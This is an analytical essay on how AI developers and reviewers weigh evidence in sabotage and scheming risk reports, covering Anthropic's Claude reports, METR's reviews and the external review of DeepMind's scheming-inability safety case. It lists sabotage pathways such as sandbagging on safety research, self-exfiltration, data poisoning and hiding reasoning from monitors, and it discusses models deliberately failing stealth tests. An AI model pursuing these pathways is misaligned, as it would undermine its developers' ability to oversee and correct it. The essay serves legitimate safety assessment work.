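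## How do AI developers weigh evidence in words?

In their published risk reports, AI developers mostly weigh the evidence in words, without calculating probabilities or bounds. An early example is Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful action that a model takes by itself, against its developer's wishes, and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It gives no precise probability because it doesn't think the dangers are understood well enough for its staff to agree on one.

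### Three arguments that did not hold up

The authors had planned something simpler. One of them, Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes a plan for three largely independent arguments:

- The model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage.
- The model does not intend to commit it.
- If the model tried, the developer would notice and step in before anything too bad happened.

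Three strong, independent arguments would have been very reassuring, because with 10% doubt about each, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. The first fails for simple kinds of sabotage, because current models can already do a fair amount of harm without monitoring. The second came closest. Bowman is fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malign intentions, but can't rule out that something unusual in one conversation might make a model act out of character. The third fell short because no frontier developer had all the necessary monitoring in place.

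The authors instead listed nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe. They defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its safeguards, then for each of the nine wrote an argument about how the evidence fits together. The work took about six months and filled some 60 pages. They spent most of the later months asking hundreds of people practical questions, such as who would see a model misbehave and whom they would tell. Bowman says that working on a real system exposed constraints that earlier exercises with hypothetical models had missed.

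Bowman avoids the term "safety case" because in other industries it implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, avoid it because it implies that the developer has achieved a level of risk fixed in advance, and they only wanted to describe the level that exists. The second reason matters more for the structure of the argument, because if the evidence had pointed to a moderate risk, a safety case would have failed, but a risk report would just have described the risk as moderate, and someone else would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

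OpenAI has similar doubts about rigour but still uses the term "safety case". In its reviews before a model's release, OpenAI answers a yes-or-no question, which suits a safety case better than a risk report. Google DeepMind also uses the term. In 2025 it published a safety case that relies mainly on the first of Bowman's three arguments: a model that fails certain tests of stealth and self-knowledge is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming.

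### Nine pathways to harm

Anthropic's pilot report starts with three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially if it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

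Each claim rests on several kinds of evidence. For the second claim, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models, the general limits of Opus 4 and three sets of tests. In one set, the model had to do a harmless task while secretly completing a harmful one. When it could reason at length in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic says it is not highly confident that these tests drew out everything the model could do.

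For each of the nine pathways, Anthropic estimates how many harmful actions the model would have to take and how difficult they would be. It then lists "mitigating factors" and rates each as strong, moderate or weak by how much it adds to the overall assurance. Two factors appear in every pathway: the model's lack of propensity (it probably wouldn't try) and monitoring (someone would probably notice).

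| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
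| Leaking the developer's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | A moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

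The same evidence gets different ratings in different rows. The third general claim is that Opus 4 has no stable harmful goal, which a model would probably need to do harm many times in unconnected conversations. That claim is less reassuring about leaks, because one strange conversation could be enough to cause one. Leaks are also simple, so the first two general claims don't help much either. Anthropic considers leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways, but thinks they would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct ones.

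Anthropic claims only that the same evidence and safeguards would apply to any other severe form of sabotage, not that its list of nine pathways is complete. A CAE diagram would need a similar side-claim to justify dividing the risk into nine parts. Anthropic's claim is hard to test because a critic has to think of a tenth pathway and then work out whether the existing arguments cover it.

### How the ratings combine in one pathway

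The first pathway is about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. If Anthropic relied on Opus 4 for safety research, the model could slow that research down by writing faulty code, wasting time or recommending poor ideas. Anthropic lists these factors against it, along with one more weak factor that it redacted:

- Strong: the model is unlikely to have goals that would make it sandbag so often.
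- Moderate: no critical part of the research relies on Claude alone, without frequent human participation and review.
- Weak: users or automated monitoring would probably catch a model that sandbagged regularly.
- Weak: in tests, the model was only moderately good at sandbagging without being noticed.

Anthropic argues that monitoring may miss one piece of deliberately bad work, since it can look like an ordinary mistake, but that one piece does little damage. To do serious damage, the model would have to underperform repeatedly, which takes a consistent goal, and Anthropic's tests found no sign of one. Anthropic also argues that if the model sandbagged anyway, the people who work with it would limit the harm. Anthropic expects sandbagging to at most triple the time needed to run a particular experiment or build a safeguard.

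The strong factor provides most of the support for the conclusion, while the last adds almost nothing because Anthropic says it doesn't rely on that test. The prose makes these differences clear, but it gives no rule for combining one strong, one moderate and several weak factors into a conclusion of "very low".

Any rule would need numbers. Suppose a strong factor removes 90% of the risk, a moderate one 60% and a weak one 20%. If the four published factors work independently, about 2.6% of the original risk remains:

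0.10 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

If the other three factors add nothing once the strong one has failed, 10% of the original risk remains, nearly four times as much. Either result could fit the label "very low", depending on the size of the original risk, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

The factors are probably not independent. Anthropic trusts both its tests of Opus 4's goals and its monitoring partly because it thinks the model is bad at hiding things. If the model is better at hiding simple things than Anthropic believes, the strong factor and one of the weak ones both become weaker.

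### What the reviewers accepted

Anthropic gave drafts to its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both saw evidence that the public version leaves out. According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the main claims one by one. METR agreed with the first general claim, "mostly" agreed with the other two, and agreed that each of the nine pathways adds little risk. It listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft of its review, but thought none was serious enough to change the conclusion.

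METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden misalignment. The second general claim covers only complex tasks, but a model might learn in training not to mention a harmful goal, or to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, and neither is obviously complex. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about both the model's goals and the monitoring. It still considered this kind of misalignment unlikely in Opus 4, because of the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

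METR also found it unclear how much each piece of evidence mattered. Anthropic had supported the first general claim with test results, informal impressions and the model's similarity to earlier ones, without ranking them. It had also mentioned that people could easily trick the model into breaking its rules, which in METR's view is almost no evidence of whether it can do complex work. In prose, an irrelevant fact can add to the general impression without anyone having to defend it. In a CAE diagram, the author would have had to write down the step from "easy to trick" to "unreliable at complex tasks", and might have noticed how weak it was.

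The most useful result of the review may have been the correction of a factual mistake that a diagram would not have prevented. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

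### The format in 2026

Anthropic kept the format for later models. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again combined general claims with a list of pathways, now eight. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and again agreed that the risk was very low.

METR was more critical of another report from the same month. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of AI automating research and development, including research on AI itself, was very low. Its main reason was that Anthropic's staff did not think Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, based on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

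An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the chance was very low. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, although one never directly answered the question. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give the reassuring answer in such a conversation, though it had no specific reason to think this had happened.

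METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Someone who read only METR's verdict on the risk would not know that it had rejected the report's argument.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its two main parts cover whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether an attempt would succeed, and six pathways follow. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model was more capable and worked more independently.

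The ratings had changed more than the verdict. Four of the nine pathways had at least one strong factor in the pilot report, but none did in the April update. For sandbagging on safety research, lack of propensity fell from strong to moderate, and the possible delay to an experiment or safeguard rose from triple to quadruple. The two sets of ratings may not be fully comparable, because each rating describes a factor's contribution to the overall assurance and Anthropic had reorganised the argument. Even so, a reader can't tell how many more ratings would have to fall before the verdict changed from "very low" to "low".

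In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report is also closer to a formula. It separates the forms of misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from those it may have missed, and treats the risk from each as a product of several factors. The values of the factors are still words, such as "very low" and "somewhat low", so nobody can multiply them.

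### How low is "very low"?

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document on two new models. The summary had the alignment risk as "low", but the main text had "very low". The error was as large as the deliberate change in the risk rating two months later. METR's review of the pilot report has a similar inconsistency, describing the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. Somebody would probably have noticed these inconsistencies sooner if "low" had stood for 1% and "very low" for 0.01%.

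People have long known that such words are ambiguous. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Some organisations now define the words they use for probabilities. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses it for anything up to 10%. But when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, readers tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the official meanings, even when they could look the meanings up. They did better when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words.

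Under the American definitions, a reviewer might call claims (a) and (b) and the warrant in the seven-day argument "very likely" (80% to 95%), and claim (c) "likely" (55% to 80%). If the four are independent, the chance that they are all true could be anywhere from 28% to 69%, so someone who had only the words would not know whether the argument was more likely to hold than to fail. The reviewer's original figures gave 65%.

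These scales are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. The American range for "very unlikely" starts at 5%, which is 500,000 times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million. In ordinary English, a developer could call both risks "very low".

"Strong evidence" is also unclear, because even people who define it numerically disagree. The statistician Harold Jeffreys used "strong" for evidence that is roughly 10 to 30 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery later used it for evidence that is 20 to 150 times as likely. If a shutdown test is 15 times as likely to succeed when claim (c) is true as when it is false, a success would be strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale but not on Kass and Raftery's. Anthropic does not define its ratings numerically.

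### Judgement in place of a formula

Words are a reasonable choice when nobody has good numbers. Most evidence about a model's goals is material such as test transcripts, staff reports and comparisons with earlier models, which is hard to convert into probabilities. A figure such as 0.3% would imply knowledge that Anthropic doesn't have, and readers might repeat it without its caveats.

Judgement can also deal with overlapping evidence, which the simple formulas handle badly. A person who notices that two factors depend on the same assumption can give the second one less weight without estimating a correlation. Authors can also explain why they changed a weight. In the April update, Anthropic says it relied less than before on its experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases. This explanation is useful even though Anthropic doesn't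 say how much less it relied on that experience.

When developers weigh evidence in words, two careful readers can accept every rating and still disagree about the overall conclusion, with no way to find out which of them made a mistake. With numerical methods, they could at least trace the disagreement to a particular figure or formula.

A list of rated factors can also leave unclear whether the argument needs all of them. Suppose a developer wrote up the seven-day argument in Anthropic's style, with strong support for detection, moderate support for revision and weak support for shutdown. The model has to get through all three stages within the week, so weak support for shutdown leaves the whole claim weak, but a reader used to the pilot report might take it for a small bonus on top of the other two. The ratings work well for separate layers of protection, where any one layer may be enough,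 but for a chain of steps the author has to add that every step is necessary.

Loose arguments are riskier when someone has a reason to distort them. A developer under commercial pressure could raise its ratings of a few factors from weak to moderate without stating anything false. A capable, deceptive model could appear safe by doing well on many small tests, each of which would add a little reassurance. Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was incapable of deception on that scale. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, as Anthropic expected when it wrote the pilot report.

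As a partial remedy, Anthropic ended the pilot report with a table of the claims that its conclusion depends on and examples of events that would cast doubt on them. Some of these examples are specific, such as a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests, or a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what the model is doing. An outsider with access to the facts could check either one without knowing what "moderate" means.

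METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models will perform. If Anthropic published these predictions with probabilities, readers could eventually compare its confidence with how often it was right.

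## What do reviewers find, and does the format help them?

METR's reviewers could question Anthropic's staff and see non-public evidence, but six people who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case had to work mainly from published documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) explains that DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months between them. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's seven authors, helped to create, so the team had some interest in showing that the method works.

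### DeepMind's argument

The safety case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no such goals. It argued that the model was too limited to do severe harm even if it had them. Shortened and lightly reworded, the argument is:

**Claim:** The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it was misaligned.

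- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
  - Stealth: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the model is under similar oversight.
  - Situational awareness: experts agree that a model would need it.
- The model lacks at least one of the two.
  - Stealth: the model does worse than people on a set of five tests.
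  - Situational awareness: the model does badly on a set of 11 tests.

Stealth here is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind only has to show that it lacks one of them. A reader who is 80% sure that the model lacks each ability, independently, can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But the reviewers doubted that a model needs both. A stealthy model might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities, but the same reader could be only 64% sure of that.

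They also criticised the "or" itself, because CAE guidance discourages arguments that need only one of two sub-claims. This criticism is weaker, since DeepMind's conclusion follows from its premises. The main dispute is over whether severe harm requires both abilities.

### Which steps found the problems

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. At this stage they had already noted many of the problems in their final paper and could tell that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more problems. All the reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the exercise doesn't show what they would have found without a method.

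The reviewers then checked the scope of the case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in an earlier paper it had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that society hasn't agreed on one, and that nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. They defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

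In the scope check, the reviewers found other points that the published documents left unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The case might cover only the model, or also the tools and memory that staff connect to it. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms may be unfair to a research paper.

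Two reviewers next checked the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that an AI might act too fast for its overseers, and that economic pressure might lead a company to oversee AI less closely than it oversees people. DeepMind expected its argument to hold in the near future anyway, but it neither estimated the risk from each doubt nor explained why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers insisted on an answer.

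They also found missing warrants. DeepMind claimed that its tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require, and cited evidence for this claim without arguing why the evidence supports it.

The reviewers found a weak premise when they checked the sources. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. Here the diagram helped, because the reviewers knew from its label what evidence to look for.

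They then looked for counter-examples and found two incidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

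Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would have succeeded, but they show that ordinary checks can let a disastrous change through. A saboteur could disguise a change as the same sort of mistake. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A better example, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid unauthorised bets that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008.

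The reviewers also worked out their own routes to severe harm. In one, an engineer gives an AI coding assistant access to systems close to Google's live services. The assistant changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. Under heavier traffic, the new settings bring down Google Cloud for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. Stealth and situational awareness might make this outage more likely, but it could happen without them, even if DeepMind's test results were entirely accurate. DeepMind could exclude this route by limiting its top-level claim to scheming, as it did in most of the paper's text but not in the diagram.

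### Weighing the test results

Two reviewers used the reasoning behind confirmation measures to judge how strongly the model's poor results supported DeepMind's claims.

Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail these tests because it gives up easily or is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation well.

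Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In one the model had to hide evidence of what it had done, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. Another test, on steering people towards bad decisions, counted slightly against the claim, because current models swayed the decision 35% to 56% of the time without the person noticing.

The two reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model does badly at tasks like these, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They graded the evidence in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A more exact score also would not have settled the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measure the right thing. The reviewers found the exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from several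 angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

At the end, the team returned to the doubts from the first reading and found that the later steps had not developed several significant ones. One was that DeepMind considered only whether the model could scheme, not whether it would. Another was that the case mixes an argument that the model lacks an ability with an argument that people would stop it.

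The reviewers add that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. The later steps therefore seem to have helped most by turning general doubts into specific objections that DeepMind could answer. Four person-months is also a lot of work for one round of comments when developers release models quickly. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review GSN diagrams. That could be much faster, but a developer would then have to argue that the reviewing model was trustworthy.

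### Arguing for safety or against it

Anyone who writes a safety case is looking for reasons to call the system safe. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this would bias researchers. The bias would be worse at an AI company, because the company would want to look good and very likely wouldn't stop if its safety case failed. Greenblatt would rather companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, interviews with staff and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out.

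Some evidence suggests that engineers find more problems when they argue that a system is unsafe than when they argue that it is safe. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes the safety cases that BlackBerry QNX, a software company, prepared for its operating system. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six, each in both GSN and a Bayesian network, and the outside auditors accepted them. For the 2018 case, engineers still used GSN but added eliminative argumentation, which meant arguing that the system was unsafe and then trying to remove each doubt. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed some immediately, and the rest led to 13 formal requests to the certification body for time to fix them.

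One of the problems concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on every change to the code. They said yes when asked whether they followed this rule, but when asked to think of a time when someone hadn't, some said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising a change. They had worried about this for a while but had never thought it serious enough to report. An AI developer could do the same with claim (c) by asking staff what might delay a shutdown instead of whether the procedure works.

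This was not a controlled experiment. The engineers were on their seventh case, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and Hobbs was describing a change at his own company. He also notes that ordinary audits could have found all of the published examples, although they hadn't in six attempts.

Greenblatt also considers a strong argument for safety cases. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. A lack of evidence is a reason to pause if the developer has to prove safety, but it looks like permission to go ahead if critics have to prove danger.

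Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would produce bad ones. Greenblatt also doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to make anyone act. The proposed compromise is to include the safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risks throughout development, so the objection applies to how AI researchers use safety cases and not to the method. This is only a partial answer, because Greenblatt is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will write, and a better description of good practice doesn't change those incentives.

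Another possible remedy is a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that decision-makers should review risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally designed to replace safety cases. But a method that fails as a replacement could still be useful as an addition. I think a more serious worry is that a weak risk case may only mean that nobody looked hard for the danger, and a board could mistake it for evidence of safety.

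Counter-cases avoid some of this difficulty because reviewers writing them don't have to show that harm is likely. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, human oversight, and evidence about the finished product. In the seven-day example, a reviewer writing a risk case would have to argue that a dangerous model is likely to stay online for weeks, while one writing a counter-case could simply argue that a successful drill is no reason to expect executives to order a real shutdown.

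The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This balances the developer's bias with an opposite bias, because people who look for faults in a long argument nearly always find some.

### When the model may be an adversary

Safety engineers mostly try to prevent accidents. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, argues that the AI risks developers want to address with safety cases involve an adversary, who may be a person misusing the model or the model itself. An aircraft is hard to make safe because it has so many parts, but none of them is trying to make it crash. Shlegeris therefore doubts that safety cases are a good template for AI. Engineers have tried to write similar cases for security, but Feakins and colleagues cite work by Alexander and colleagues that found practical difficulties in moving from safety to security.

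A developer can allow for an adversary by assuming one in the argument. DeepMind did this when it granted that the model might be misaligned and asked what it could then do. But its evidence still came from tests that a misaligned model could fail on purpose. DeepMind listed this possibility as a defeater, and the reviewers opened their counter-case about the tests with it.

Deliberate failure could greatly weaken the evidence from stealth tests. Suppose a model without stealth fails the tests 95% of the time, while a stealthy model that does its best fails only 10% of the time. If a reader is initially 50% confident that the model lacks stealth, a failure raises that confidence to about 90%. Now suppose half of all stealthy models would fail on purpose. Stealthy models would then fail 55% of the time, and the same result would raise the reader's confidence only to 63%.

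More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that hides its ability in one test will probably hide it in the next. The developer needs other evidence, such as results from methods that try to draw out hidden abilities or from studies of the model's internal workings. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for using neither.

Defenders of safety cases can also reply that the duty to justify a risky product doesn't depend on how closely AI resembles an aircraft. An adversary makes a convincing safety case harder to write, but if nobody can write one for a powerful model, decision-makers need to know that.

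### Evidence from before the final tests

Researchers usually recommend safety cases for AI because other industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reason fails if AI developers only test the finished model and skip those industries' other methods, such as systematically searching for hazards.

The DeepMind review supports this criticism. DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. But the reviewers found no record of each hazard's causes and severity, no argument that the list was complete and no target for how low the risk should be. They note that other safety-critical industries never treat product tests as sufficient on their own. For example, a small update could change the model after the tests, and a model with access to the company's code could tamper with them.

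Evidence about the development process has limits too. A developer that filters weapons material out of the training data still has to test whether the model learned it some other way. The reviewers also want a figure for the risk each hazard still poses after safeguards, but nobody can reliably calculate one for a model's hidden goals. The reviewers accept that these gaps are common across the field. Even without probabilities, a developer could record which hazards it considered and what it did about each one during training.

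Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues, who imply that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that these arguments may matter more for more capable systems, because a more capable and opaque system depends more on the care of the people around it. This seems right, particularly for claim (c), which is entirely about how a company behaves under pressure.

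### Diagrams, tables and prose

According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), the main benefit that organisations report after adopting GSN is that its diagrams make safety arguments easier to understand. These organisations may not be neutral judges, since they chose the notation and trained their staff to use it, and few controlled studies compare GSN with prose.

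*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument. Hobbs later cited it as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The experiment is therefore more about how people build arguments than about whether reviewers find more mistakes in a diagram than in prose.

Researchers in computer security have studied readers more directly, with mixed results. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students in their experiments understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared two groups who worked with diagrams of possible attacks, one with graphical notes about the risks and the other with notes in text. The groups understood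 the risks equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task on average.

These findings may not apply to safety cases. A table of security risks is mostly a list, whereas the reader of a safety case has to judge whether one claim follows from another. A reader can also understand an argument without finding what is wrong with it. For example, someone could understand the seven-day argument perfectly and never wonder whether executives would give the order.

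A diagram doesn't fix unclear wording. Attwood and Kelly (2015) point out in *Controlled Expression for Assurance Case Development* that readers can still misunderstand the claims, their scope and the reasoning between them even when the author adds a graphical notation. DeepMind's diagram put its claim about "severe harm" in a box, but this didn't make the term any clearer.

A better experiment would give groups of reviewers the same safety case in GSN, CAE or prose, with the same mistakes planted in each version. Researchers could then compare how many mistakes each group found and how long they took. The planted mistakes should include missing hazards as well as missing steps, because a diagram probably helps more with missing steps. Researchers should also ask half of each group to argue that the system is unsafe. At QNX, that change of task may have mattered more than the notation, since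 the engineers had used GSN all along.
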